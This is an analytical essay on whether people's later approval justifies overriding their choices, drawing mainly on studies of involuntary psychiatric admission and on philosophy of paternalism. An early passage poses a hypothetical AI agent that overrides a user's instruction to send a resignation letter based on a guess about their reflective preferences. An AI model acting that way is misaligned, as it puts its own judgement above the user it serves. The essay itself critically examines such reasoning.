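# When People Later Endorse Having Their Immediate Choices Overridden: The Evidence and Its Use in AI Design

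## What it means to override a choice and endorse it later

Doctors, parents, lawmakers and engineers sometimes refuse people what they ask for, or impose what they have turned down, and defend this by saying that they will later be glad. Involuntary admission to a psychiatric hospital is a standard example. Police bring a woman to a hospital during a psychotic episode, when she has lost touch with reality. She says that nothing is wrong with her and that she wants to go home, but a doctor admits her anyway, under a law that allows it. Three months later, an interviewer asks her whether admitting her was right. Researchers have asked patients in ten European countries that question. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 847 of 1,353 patients approved of their admission.

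An *immediate choice* is what a person asks for, refuses or picks at the moment of decision, such as the woman's wish to go home. An *override* is an act that blocks, delays or replaces an immediate choice for the person's own sake, as the doctor's act did. *Later endorsement* is the person's own judgement afterwards that the override was right. The woman gives it if she tells the interviewer that the doctor was right.

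That definition covers only interference for the person's own sake, which philosophers call *paternalism*. Dworkin (1972), in *Paternalism*, defines it roughly as interfering with people's liberty for reasons that refer only to their own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. He admits that pure examples are hard to find. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets look paternalistic, yet Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld one on the ground that injured riders might end up living at public expense. If riders later came to like their helmets, that would strengthen the paternalistic case for the law but not the court's. Similarly, if a hospital admits a man because he has threatened his neighbour, his later approval does not strengthen the case for admitting him, which rests on the neighbour's safety.

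Designers of AI systems now face the question too. Suppose a user tells an AI agent, late at night and in a temper, to send a resignation letter. The system can do what the user asks, or it can act on a guess about the user's *reflective preference*, meaning what they would want after thinking it over with the relevant information and unimpaired judgement. Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly, but people do say whether they endorse a decision later, so later endorsement is a natural check on such guesses. The experience of people whom doctors, parents and governments have overruled is the obvious place to learn how good that check is.

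### How much force an intervention uses

Interventions differ in how far the person's stated choice still governs what happens.

| Intervention | Example | What becomes of the immediate choice |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A lender must state the true interest rate | It takes effect, and the person knows more |
| Default | An employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out | It takes effect if the person states one |
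| Delay | A couple must wait before they can divorce | It takes effect later, if the person still wants it |
| Refusal | A beach bars swimmers when no lifeguard is on duty | It does not take effect |
| Physical compulsion | A hospital holds and medicates a patient who wants to leave | Something else happens to the person by force |

The last three are overrides. A default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, is a *nudge*. Nudges *steer* choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or changing costs much. An employee whose default is a pension plan, for example, can still decline it. Someone who is later glad of a default has endorsed being steered, which is weaker than endorsing being stopped.

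How forcefully an intervention overrides a choice is different from how much effect it has. A default that hardly anyone notices may change more lives than a waiting period that everyone resents. A delay can also have the same effect as a refusal if the person wanted something that was only available that night.

Dworkin doesn't count warnings as paternalism, because telling a borrower the true rate of interest doesn't meaningfully restrict his liberty. His discussion of suicide shows why measures between a warning and a prohibition matter. He thinks rational people would reject an absolute prohibition but accept an enforced waiting period, because they know that fear and depression pass. More generally, he argues that a society must use the least restrictive alternative, even at great expense. By that rule, a person's later endorsement of a refusal is not enough to justify refusing, because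 a warning might have stopped her just as well.

Pressure complicates the scale because it can change what people choose before anyone overrides them. Bioethics Today's *Context Matters* describes a hierarchy of pressures that the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum developed for mental health care: rational persuasion, leverage from a personal relationship, offers, then threats. On their account, coercion begins with threats, so a patient who signs herself in because the doctor will otherwise call the police is coerced, even though her admission is formally voluntary. A threat of compulsion should be grouped with compulsion because it removes the same option.

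### Four things a person may endorse

When the woman in the example says "it was right", she might mean any or all of four things. She might approve of the *result* because she is better off than she would have been. She might think the *decision* to admit her was correct given what the doctor could know that night. She might approve of the *way it was done*. Or she might support a *general rule* that doctors should have the power to do this to people in her state.

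Being glad about the result of a decision is different from approving of the decision. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) gives the example of a prankster who throws your bag into a river when neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be delighted with how things turned out and still demand that the prankster pay for your ruined belongings. Because a good outcome may be entirely due to luck, an argument for overriding people's choices needs their approval of the decision itself.

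Patients often judge the decision to hospitalise them separately from how staff carried it out. For *Impact of coercive measures on life stories* (2011), Sibitz, Scheutz and colleagues interviewed 15 people in and around Vienna who had been hospitalised against their will. One later accepted that the admission had been necessary, but thought half an hour's conversation would have made the physical restraint and forced drugs unnecessary. Most of the 15 criticised how staff had used force, whether or not they thought force had been needed. Some also judged each of their admissions separately, and one person called three out of six completely unnecessary.

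A larger American study found the same split. Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed patients within two days of admission and again some weeks after discharge. About half of those who had at first denied needing hospital now said that they had needed it. Their ratings of how coerced they had been, how fairly staff had treated them and how they had felt about it did not change, although a general improvement in mood should have made those ratings more favourable too. In South Africa, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been there.

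Approving of a rule is different from endorsing its use on oneself. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2023), in *Involuntary hospitalization for treatment purpose; an act of caregiving?*, interviewed nine patients in Copenhagen with schizophrenia diagnoses, whom doctors had admitted involuntarily because they needed treatment, not because they were an immediate danger. All nine agreed that danger to oneself or others justifies admitting a psychotic person by force. Six also accepted forced admission for some people who only need help, but the situations they described were consistently unlike their own. None thought their own admission had been entirely necessary. One woman had called the police about a stranger who was berating herself outside the woman's door. When asked whether it would be reasonable for others to do the same if she seemed to behave that way, she said it would, but that she did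 not act like that.

Another participant in that study was content with her stay and its length, and would not oppose a future one, yet she maintained that she had been well all along and had needed neither admission nor treatment. A satisfaction survey would presumably count her as a success. With nine volunteers, the study can show that such combinations of views exist, but not how common they are.

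The four objects are also related to each other. In the European interviews, 58 per cent of patients whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission, compared with 65 per cent of the rest. Forced medication may make people view the whole decision less favourably, or staff may use it on patients who were less likely to approve anyway.

### From approval to justification

The idea that later approval could justify an override entered modern philosophy through a remark about children. Dworkin observes that children lack some of the capacities that rational decisions need (they are bad at waiting for rewards, for instance) and that parents may therefore restrict them. But a parent who does so is wagering that the child will come to see the wisdom of the restriction, which Dworkin calls "future-oriented consent". In the essay, this wager limits the power that the child's immaturity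 gives the parent, although the phrase has long been used to justify paternalism.

For adults, Dworkin instead relies on agreement beforehand. He rejects the older argument that coercing an irrational man is only doing what he really wants, and so doesn't interfere with him at all. The clearest case of prior agreement is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he later begs for release, because he wants protection against that change of mind. Most paternalistic laws have no such order behind them, so Dworkin asks what fully rational people would agree to if they knew their own weaknesses. He suggests they would take out a kind of social insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, decisions they make under extreme pressure, and dangers they fail to grasp. They would also know how ignorant, ill-willed and stupid lawmakers can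 be, and would want to keep such interference to a minimum, so he puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities.

Dworkin does appeal to later judgement at one point. He imagines a driver who knows the accident statistics and still insists that fastening a seat belt is too much trouble. He thinks this weighing is irrational, partly because the driver, if badly hurt, would look back and admit that the inconvenience was not so great. But most people who drive without a belt on a given day do not crash, and looking back, they would weigh the many small annoyances of fastening it against no injury. Anyone forecasting later endorsement has to specify which outcome the person will be looking back from.

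Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, brought the argument into mental health law in his 1975 monograph *Mental Health and Law*. American states were moving towards committing only people who were provably dangerous. Stone doubted that psychiatrists could predict danger. According to Peele's (1976) review of the monograph, Stone also warned that such a standard would release the patients whom hospitals could treat and hold the ones they could not. He wanted to leave dangerous conduct to the criminal law and base commitment on benefit to the patient, which he called the "thank you" theory. In Peele's wording, the criterion is whether former patients, once rational again, would thank the people who had locked them up and treated them against their will.

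Robitscher (1978), in a review of *Mental Health and Law*, quotes Stone's own test, which differs slightly from Peele's wording. The test is whether a reasonable man, given the patient's illness and suffering, would give up a certain amount of freedom in that particular institution in exchange for treatment with a known range of results in similar cases. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, an incompetent refusal, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. Patients who recover and feel no gratitude count against the commitment on Peele's wording, but on Stone's they might simply be less reasonable than the reasonable man. Surveys of real patients would then bear on the theory only indirectly. Stone's version is stricter about the institution, however, because commitment to a bad ward fails the test no matter how confused the patient was.

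The most ambitious version holds that later consent can authorise an intervention just as earlier consent does. The philosopher Rosemary Carter developed it in 1977, and Chwang defends it against critics who had largely discredited it. One of them, Donald VanDeVeer, objected that a patient might die before consenting, which would make the rightness of the act a matter of chance. Chwang replies that earlier consent has the same problem, since a surgeon may have every reason to believe that a patient agreed when the patient did not. He thinks we should judge that surgeon and a person who reasonably expected later consent in the same way. He also argues that consenting afterwards means *not minding*, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or demand compensation, and has nothing to do with gratitude.

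That definition makes the theory coherent but much harder to satisfy. The American patients who came to see that they had needed to be in hospital, but still felt coerced, still minded what had been done to them. Chwang addresses a further difficulty. A man who forces sex on a woman because he expects her to approve afterwards has raped her, whatever she says later. Chwang answers that sex is special, and that refusals of sex outweigh consent given at other times. That may be right, but if the reason is that refusals about one's own body carry unusual weight, the exception would seem to cover forced injections too, and the theory would no longer apply to the cases it was most needed for.

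Wertheimer (1993) makes a more modest claim in *A philosophical examination of coercion for mental health issues*. In a passage that Gardner and colleagues quote, Wertheimer says that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve of coercive treatment, this does not remove the force of their earlier refusal, but it suggests that the doctors may have been right "not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal". On this view, approval is mostly evidence about future patients. If most people who refused treatment in a certain state later say that they needed it, doctors learn something about how far to trust similar refusals. The earlier patients were still coerced, and they may still be owed an apology for how it was done. Gardner and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own data, and add that "thank you" is a somewhat misleading name for the theory because patients are seldom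 thankful.

Of these arguments, Wertheimer's requires the weakest factual assumptions and fits the evidence best, but it doesn't specify how many patients make a "reasonable number". Dworkin adapts the old maxim about criminal trials to say that it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one person to unjustly lose their liberty. He did not intend this as a statistical threshold, but read as a ratio, it requires at least two people to be rightly stopped for every one wrongly stopped, or about 67 per cent. The European approval rate of just under 63 per cent would narrowly miss that threshold, even on the generous assumption that everyone who approved was rightly admitted and that the treatment itself had not produced their approval. A lower rate might be enough when refusing treatment risks death, but two thirds looks far too low when the benefit is slight.

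## How later endorsement is measured, and what the numbers leave out

Comparing an approval rate with a threshold such as two thirds makes sense only if the rate is limited to people who objected at the time and were overridden. It should measure the share of them who later endorse the override. A patient who wanted to be in hospital all along should not be counted, whatever her legal status, because nobody overrode her choice.

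Other ways of counting can give very different figures. In the American interviews reported in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, 262 patients answered both at admission and after discharge. The share who said afterwards that they had needed hospital varies widely depending on which of those patients are counted.

| Whose answers count | Share who said afterwards that they had needed hospital |
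|---|---|
| Everyone who answered both times | 85% (222 of 262) |
| Patients who had denied needing hospital | 52% (33 of 64) |
| Patients who had denied it and felt coerced | 44% (20 of 45) |
| Patients who had denied it and came in under a commitment order | 39% |

Only the last two rows come close to measuring later endorsement of an overridden choice. Most of the 85 per cent had agreed with the hospital from the start. The 52 per cent, the study's main result, includes patients who thought they didn't need to be there but signed themselves in anyway, as 41 per cent of the doubters had. Counting people who felt coerced usefully includes those who signed in under threat, but that group has only 45 people, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 30 to 59 per cent.

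The timing of questions about coercion also matters. *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care*, a review, describes some studies in which patients felt less coerced at discharge than at admission, and others in which they felt the same. Researchers who ask patients at follow-up whether they had felt forced may therefore identify a different group than if they had asked on the first day.

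Even the bottom row is an imperfect measure, because believing you don't need hospital is different from objecting to going. A man can doubt that he is ill but go to please his wife, or know that he is ill but refuse because his last stay frightened him. Ideally, researchers would record whether each person wants the intervention just before it happens, then later ask the same person whether it was right.

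### Why legal status is a poor stand-in for objection

Most surveys of this kind interview patients admitted under compulsory powers and treat all of them as having objected. Hustoft, Larsen and colleagues (2022) checked that assumption in *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, using 3,051 admissions to Norwegian emergency wards in 2005 and 2006. Staff asked patients at intake whether they wanted to be admitted. Of the 1,232 compulsory patients, 366 (29.7 per cent) said yes. Sixty-four voluntary patients said no.

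Hustoft and colleagues suggest that referring doctors compel some patients who are willing to go to hospital because they often don't know the patient, worry that he will walk out and come to harm, and want to protect themselves legally. Norwegian law also gives doctors a reason to use compulsion from the start if they expect a patient to change his mind, because a hospital there generally may not move a voluntary patient to compulsory status after admission unless he is an obvious and serious danger. Danish hospitals have more freedom to detain a patient later, so the same person might be admitted voluntarily in Denmark.

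The Norwegian figure may count as willing some patients who changed their minds after they arrived, because the admitting staff filled in the answers on a form with no space for the date. Still, the split between willing and unwilling patients is consistent with how they were brought in. Police had transported 62 per cent of the involuntary patients who did not want admission, against 31 per cent of those who did.

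Patients may not know their legal status either, so it is a poor guide to what they experienced. Hustoft and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian study in which 41 per cent of involuntary patients believed they were voluntary and 32 per cent of voluntary patients believed they were involuntary. *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, a web survey in Japan, found that 27 per cent of former inpatients did not know the legal form of their latest admission.

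A rough correction shows how much this could matter. In the European interviews, 62.6 per cent of involuntary patients approved of their admission after three months. Suppose that 29.7 per cent of them had wanted to come in, as in Norway, and that all of these still approved. Then out of every 100 patients, about 30 approvals come from people whom nobody overrode. The other 33 come from the 70 who objected, which is an endorsement rate of 47 per cent. More generally, if *H* is the headline rate, *w* the share who were willing and *A* the approval rate among the willing, the rate among objectors is

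(*H* − *wA*) / (1 − *w*).

If only 80 per cent of the willing patients approved, the rate among objectors would be 55 per cent. The share of willing patients in Bulgaria or Spain may differ from Norway's, so neither number is an estimate of the actual European rate. But a comfortable majority of involuntary patients could approve even if only a minority of those whom doctors actually overrode did.

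### What the question is, and what counts as yes

Willing patients may also answer differently depending on how the question is worded. Such a patient may well say no when asked whether her *involuntary* admission was justified, because she would have come anyway, but she will probably say yes when asked whether it was right that she went into hospital. Researchers who followed patients from 22 English hospitals for a year asked whether the involuntary admission was justified, while the European interviewers asked, more loosely, whether it was right or wrong that the person had been admitted. This may explain part of the difference between their results.

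In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, 62 per cent of the South African patients called their stay necessary and 37 per cent were pleased about the admission. A writer could make the result look favourable or unfavourable by choosing which of these accurate figures to report. The patients also reported other feelings about their stay, with 58 per cent relieved, 41 per cent angry and 52 per cent sad. Since the shares who were relieved and sad add up to 110 per cent, at least one patient in ten was both.

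The question about necessity came from a scale that measures *insight*, meaning how well patients recognise that they are ill and need treatment. Agreeing with the hospital raises the score, so a patient whom doctors wrongly admitted will appear to have less insight if they say so. Dismissing dissenters for lacking insight is therefore risky, because their dissent is part of the evidence that they lack it.

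People also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys* measured this in an experiment with more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria, who were randomly assigned to respond to either positively or negatively framed statements about their care. Satisfaction was 95 per cent under the positive framing and 87 per cent under the negative one, and on one question the gap was 19 points. The experiment did not study people looking back on forced treatment, who may be less inclined to agree. But a 19-point effect would be enough to turn the European majority into a minority, so a question like "Do you now see that you needed help?" should make a reader suspicious.

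Researchers then have to decide which answers count as endorsement. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* used a scale from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right") and counted only ratings above 5 as approval. It therefore grouped patients who picked 5, the neutral midpoint, with those who picked 0. In the same project's ratings with Slovakia included, about 63 per cent of patients were above the midpoint, 11 per cent were on it and 27 per cent were below (percentages are rounded). Leaving out the neutral patients would raise approval to 70 per cent. Requiring a rating of at least 8, on the view that detaining someone needs more than lukewarm support, would lower it to 49 per cent.

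The American researchers avoided a neutral group by giving patients six options, from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", with no midpoint. But they then merged the three "no" answers into one category and the three "yes" answers into another, so a move from "a little no" to "a little yes" counts as a reversal, just like a move from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may have been ambivalent all along, and only willing to admit it once nobody was pressing them to go into hospital.

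### When people answer, and who is asking

Patients on a ward depend on the staff for leave, medication changes and permission to go home, so the safe answer is that the doctors were right, whether or not the patients believe it. In South Africa, the interviews took place at discharge, after the treating doctor had told patients about the study. According to *Utilisation of coercive measures in involuntary patients admitted to two psychiatric hospitals*, a later analysis of the same sample, staff had by then changed the patients' status to voluntary. That removes the legal compulsion, but a patient about to leave still has good reason to avoid an argument.

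It is sometimes possible to calculate the most this pressure could have changed a result. Of the 1,353 patients who answered in the European interviews, 152 were still in hospital. Even if all 152 approved, and only to please the staff, the approval rate among the other patients would still be 58 per cent. So pressure on the ward cannot explain most of the European result, although discharged patients who expect to need the hospital again may feel some pressure too.

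The American researchers interviewed patients after they had gone home, told them that the interviewer was not on the clinical staff, and promised confidentiality. The patients' ratings of coercion and fairness did not change, which is also evidence that they weren't answering out of fear of being sent back, since that fear would have given them reason to make those ratings more favorable too.

Asking people later reduces the pressure but gives their views more time to change. The European approval rate rose from 55 per cent at one month to 63 per cent at three months, while in one Irish group it fell from 72 per cent before discharge to 60 per cent after a year. The people who answered were not exactly the same both times in either case, so dropouts may explain some of the change.

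There is little evidence that patients are franker with an interviewer who has been a patient too. *A Comparison of Participant Information Elicited by Service User and Non-Service User Researchers* (2011) covered 548 patients in England during their first week of compulsory admission, and found no difference in how much coercion they reported to interviewers who had been hospitalised and those who had not. However, the interviewers who had been hospitalised mentioned it to only 93 of the 242 patients they saw. *Effects of Client Interviewers on Client-Reported Satisfaction With Mental Health Services* randomly assigned 120 outpatients to be interviewed by a staff member or a fellow client. Those interviewed by a fellow client gave a larger number of extremely negative answers, but overall satisfaction was the same.

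An Irish trial came closest to the question of later endorsement. Researchers randomly assigned patients who were about to leave hospital to be interviewed by either a clinician or a former patient, and the interviewers told patients which they were. The type of interviewer made no difference to whether patients thought their admission had been necessary, but 24 per cent declined to take part when a former patient asked them, compared with 8 per cent when a clinician did. The interviewer may affect whether people answer more than what they say. Because the two groups who answered were differently selected, their matching answers are weaker evidence of candour than they seem.

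### The people who never answer

The English study shows how much can depend on missing answers. Of 1,570 eligible patients, 778 agreed to a first interview and 396 gave another a year later. Of those 396, 158 (about 40 per cent) thought that their admission had been justified. Nobody knows what the other 1,174 eligible patients thought. The true share could be anywhere from about 10 per cent (158 of 1,570), if all of them disapproved, to about 85 per cent (1,332 of 1,570), if all of them approved.

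These bounds are 75 percentage points apart, which is the share of patients who are missing. Statistical adjustment can narrow the gap only by assuming something about what those patients would have said.

Neither extreme is believable, so it is more useful to ask what share of the missing patients would have had to approve for the conclusion to change. For most of the 1,570 to approve, 53 per cent of the missing patients would have had to, compared with 40 per cent of those who answered. The European majority depends less on the missing patients. Of the 2,030 patients who joined that study, 677 gave no answer at three months, so the bounds are 42 and 75 per cent. Most of the 2,030 would have approved even if only a quarter of the missing patients did. But about 48 per cent of eligible patients consented, according to the same paper, which implies that roughly 4,200 were eligible. Counting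 all of them widens the bounds to 20 and 88 per cent.

The missing patients may be less satisfied. *Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment*, a review of ways to ask patients about their care, concludes that non-response pushes satisfaction results upwards and may be related to how ill people are. Gardner and colleagues describe an earlier study by Beck and Golowka, who interviewed 104 patients at a state hospital but only 60 of them again at discharge. Patients who had done well were more likely to get the second interview. In their own study, Gardner and colleagues lost 38 per cent of the patients, mostly because they could not find them. Many of these came from a rural area where people had scattered after discharge. The lost patients had been no more likely than the others to deny needing hospital or to feel coerced. Losing people because they live far away is much less worrying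 than losing them because they are angry with the hospital, but patients who started out alike may still have ended up with different views.

A high response rate does not show that a sample is representative, because it covers only the people the researchers approached. In the South African study, 131 of 137 people responded (96 per cent). But treating doctors referred the patients who were willing to take part, and the researchers did not try to draw a random sample. The 137 may therefore leave out patients who turned the doctor down.

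### When answers change but views do not

Some researchers have selected the strongest objectors and looked at whether they softened, but this creates a statistical illusion. In a study that Gardner and colleagues also discuss, Kane and others interviewed 75 involuntary patients, picked out 35 who objected strongly to some aspect of their commitment, and questioned them again before discharge. Their answers had become significantly more positive.

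Patients who disapprove of their admission at a first interview may give higher ratings later even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 90 patients each have a settled view of 4 out of 10, but answer 2, 4 or 6 with equal likelihood, depending on the day. About 30 of them will say 2 at the first interview. If researchers select those 30 and ask again, their average answer will be about 4, because each is again equally likely to say 2, 4 or 6. Their approval will seem to have doubled. This is called *regression to the mean*, and it appears whenever people are selected for a study because of an extreme answer and that same answer is used as the starting point.

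One remedy is to interview objectors twice before the treatment could have had much effect, using one interview to select them and the other as the baseline. Another is to follow everyone and count changes in both directions. In the American study, 33 patients went from denying that they needed hospital to accepting it, and 9 went the other way. These were 52% and 5% of their starting groups, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast because the group that initially accepted the need for hospital was three times as large.

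The raw counts are a fairer test. If answers had only varied at random, in the same way at both interviews, about as many patients would have changed their answer in one direction as in the other. Random variation could therefore account for roughly 9 of the 33 patients who first denied needing hospital and later said they had needed it. That leaves a net change of 24 patients, or 38 per cent of those who had denied needing hospital. The change is real but smaller than the headline figure, and the 38 per cent still includes patients who had signed themselves in.

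### People who got their way

The approval rate among people whose choices were overridden means little without the rate among similar people whose choices were respected. Suppose that 60 per cent of people whom doctors admit to hospital against their wishes later approve of the decision, and that 80 per cent of similar people whom doctors send home later approve of that. By the standard of later endorsement, respecting the refusal would be the better policy, even though most of the people admitted came to approve.

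Researchers seldom ask people who refused admission and went home how they feel about it later, because they find their participants on wards. Those who went home may have recovered, moved away or died. The American study does include people who got what they wanted. From the start, 198 of its patients had believed they needed hospital, and 95 per cent of them still thought so afterwards. But they had agreed to come in, so their answers don't show how people feel after they refuse and the doctor lets them go.

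Asking both the patients who were overridden and those who got their way would not be quite enough, because doctors presumably send home the people who seem less ill. Only random assignment makes the groups comparable. A company can use it when testing an AI system on minor decisions, but a hospital can hardly use it to decide whom to detain. The answers of people who got their way would still be useful. If many of them said that somebody should have stopped them, it would be unusually strong evidence for overriding such choices, because a tendency to accept whatever happened could not explain those answers. That tendency could explain much of the approval that overridden patients express.

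## Involuntary psychiatric admission: what patients say afterwards

In the largest studies, 40 to 63 per cent of involuntary patients said months later that admitting them was right. Smaller studies found rates from 33 to 81 per cent. The large European and English studies include all involuntary patients, even any who were willing to be admitted.

*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* is smaller but more useful on this point, because the researchers asked patients on arrival whether they needed to be there. Between 1992 and 1994 they recruited 433 people, only 140 of them involuntary, at two university hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. About half of the patients who had denied needing hospital later said that they had needed it, but 61 per cent of the deniers admitted under a commitment order had not changed their minds. The feeling of coercion did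 not fade either.

### Approval by place and over time

The widest survey recruited 2,326 involuntary patients at sites in 11 European countries between 2003 and 2005. Interviewers asked them one and three months after admission whether admitting them had been right or wrong. The share who said it was right rose from 55 to 63 per cent, but varied widely between sites. The researchers also counted how many of seven legal protections each country gave patients, such as a court decision on the admission, guaranteed legal support, or a separate decision about treatment.

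| Country of site | Approved at one month | Approved at three months | Legal protections (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 71% | 86% | 3 |
| Germany | 64% | 70% | 7 |
| Slovakia | 67% | 69% | 5 |
| Czech Republic | 57% | 68% | 4 |
| Spain | 62% | 66% | 4 |
| Greece | 48% | 61% | 2 |
| Poland | 49% | 61% | 3 |
| Bulgaria | 45% | 58% | 4 |
| England | 47% | 54% | 1 |
| Lithuania | 39% | 51% | 3 |
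| Sweden | 58% | 46% | 5 |

The top and bottom rows exaggerate the differences between sites. Patients in Naples, the Italian site, gave an average rating of 7.25 out of 10, barely above the 7.18 in Dresden, but their ratings were more tightly bunched, so fewer fell at or below the neutral midpoint. The Swedish site had 54 patients at three months, so its drop from 58 to 46 per cent amounts to only six or seven people.

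Even so, large differences between sites remained after the researchers allowed for patients' sex, diagnosis and living situation. They noticed that patients' views tended to be more favourable where legal protection was stronger, with Germany and Slovakia near the top and England near the bottom. But Italy and Sweden don't fit that pattern, and the researchers looked for it only after seeing the results. They suggest that staff may also treat patients differently across sites, or that people in different countries may differ in what they expect of a hospital or how they use rating scales.

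Whatever the reason, an approval rate reflects the hospitals as much as the illness. Alan Stone based his test for commitment on what a reasonable man would accept in that particular institution, and these figures suggest he was right to be so specific. If a doctor in east London, where the English site was, defends an admission by citing the European average of 63 per cent, the doctor overstates approval among local patients.

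Approval may also peak and then decline. A linked national study covered the east London hospitals and twenty others across England. In those twenty, 45 per cent of patients approved of their admission at one month and 50 per cent at three months. At one year, only 40 per cent of the patients who answered across all the hospitals thought their admission had been justified. Fewer people answered by then, so the true figure is very uncertain. But there are reasons to expect some real decline. After three months a patient may mainly notice that she feels better, whereas after a year she may also have lost a job or found that her medical record still affects her. If so, the common practice of asking at around three months measures approval when it is unusually high.

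### Who comes to approve

None of the three studies found that the patients with the worst symptoms on arrival changed their minds most once treatment had worked. We would expect that pattern if refusing hospital admission were simply a symptom.

| Characteristic at or near admission | American interviews | English study, one year | European study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of symptoms | No link | No link | No link after adjustment |
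| Diagnosis | Not reported | No link | Less approval with schizophrenia |
| Sex | No link | No link | Men approved more |
| Living alone | Not reported | More approval | Less approval |
| Patient's own early view | Believing oneself mentally ill went with change | Satisfaction with treatment went with approval | Not analysed |

The English researchers asked patients about their treatment within a week of admission, when many were still very ill. Each extra point of satisfaction on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of approving of the admission a year later by 1.27, so three extra points roughly doubled them. Patients who were dissatisfied in that first week were also more likely to be readmitted involuntarily within the year, as 15 per cent of all the patients were. Perhaps good early care produces both approval and better health, or perhaps the satisfied patients were the ones who had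 been willing to come in. Either way, what people say while acutely ill is informative, and staff who dismiss it as part of the illness ignore one of the few things that predicted how these patients would fare.

In the American interviews, patients who at first denied needing hospital were more likely to change their minds if they had accepted that they had a mental illness. Of the 39 who had accepted this, 25 (64 per cent) later said they had needed to be there. (The paper gives this figure as 76 per cent, but that is the share who had accepted that they were ill among all the patients who changed their minds.) Of the 23 who had denied both the illness and the need for hospital, 8 (35 per cent) changed their minds. The standard example in arguments for overriding refusals is a patient who insists that nothing is wrong with her. She belongs to this second group, so she is among the least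 likely to endorse the override later.

Some of those patients may have been right. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way of identifying clinical errors. Patients who denied needing to be in hospital had somewhat milder symptoms on average than those who accepted it. In England, patients who were functioning better at admission were less likely to approve of it a year later, and the odds of approval fell by about 40 per cent for every extra ten points on a hundred-point scale of functioning. This could be because people remember a severe breakdown and see why someone had to step in, or because doctors admitted some people who did not need it.

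The findings on living alone conflict. In England, people who lived alone had nearly twice the odds of approving, while across Europe they gave lower ratings than people who lived with others. The researchers suggested that the English patients who lived alone might have valued the company in hospital, and that the European ones might have struggled with a crowded ward or had no family at home to talk the episode over with. Neither explanation deserves much weight, because plausible explanations were found for opposite results.

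In-depth interviews with patients from the English hospitals help explain why people reach different verdicts. Most of the patients, whether or not they approved of their admission, had felt unwell before it and out of control during treatment. Those who approved tended to say they could not have recognised the problem themselves. A schoolteacher thought that complaints from parents would otherwise have led to dismissal, and another patient, who had stabbed a relative, thought that someone would have died. Those who disapproved often agreed that they had needed help, but thought that a nurse calling twice a day or regular outpatient appointments would have been enough. They also described harm from the admission. Neighbours had watched the police lead one patient out in handcuffs, and children in the street now threw stones at the patient's windows.

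Patients who later approve of their admission mostly compare it with no treatment, while those who disapprove mostly compare it with gentler treatment, so both could be right. When researchers ask whether the admission was right, patients choose the comparison themselves. Even sincere approval may therefore mean only that hospital was better than no treatment, which does not show that force was necessary.

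Improvement in hospital is also not enough to show that patients endorse their admission. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, report that some of nine Danish patients with schizophrenia had improved but credited their contact with staff and other patients, not the hospitalisation itself. They believed that community support could have prevented the admission.

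### Force on the ward

Staff often override patients' choices again after admission. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers 2,030 of the European patients, and staff used at least one further coercive measure on 770 of them within four weeks. The researchers distinguished *seclusion* (locking a patient alone in a room), *restraint* (strapping down a limb or holding the patient for more than 15 minutes) and *forced medication*, which included cases where at least three staff members put strong psychological pressure on a patient to take a drug.

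Only forced medication was associated with lower approval of the admission. Patients who had experienced it had about 25 per cent lower odds of approving before any adjustment, and 32 per cent lower odds after adjustment for sex, diagnosis, symptoms and country. If staff had simply medicated the kinds of patients who disapprove anyway, the adjustment should have narrowed the gap. But adjusting for diagnosis or symptoms cannot remove the most obvious difference between the groups: patients who were forcibly medicated had refused the medication. Their choices about both admission and medication were overridden, and many of them presumably objected more strongly to begin with.

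The lack of a link between seclusion and later approval is only weak evidence that patients don't mind being secluded. Staff secluded just 84 patients, and the result is compatible with anything from about a third lower odds of approval to nearly double the odds. Secluded patients stayed in hospital for 65 days on average, compared with 40 for other patients, and more severe symptoms on arrival did not fully explain the difference.

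*Effect of coercive measures on mental health status in adult psychiatric populations* (Baggio, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) examined patients' health rather than their approval, using records of more than 178,000 Swiss hospital stays between 2019 and 2021. The researchers weighted the records so that patients who had and had not experienced coercive measures matched on age, diagnosis, aggression at admission and other recorded characteristics. At discharge, the coerced patients scored 1.9 points worse on a 48-point scale of psychiatric and social problems. The gap was largest for restraint, at 2.8 points, and was 2.0 points for forced medication.

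The differences are small, and coercion may not have caused them. A patient who deteriorates in the second week is more likely to be restrained, and Baggio and colleagues concede that measurements taken only at admission and discharge cannot separate that deterioration from the effect of the restraints. The results nevertheless make it hard to argue that such measures are good for patients overall. They may still be justified as a way to stop someone from getting hurt in the next hour, but that would not show that they work as treatment.

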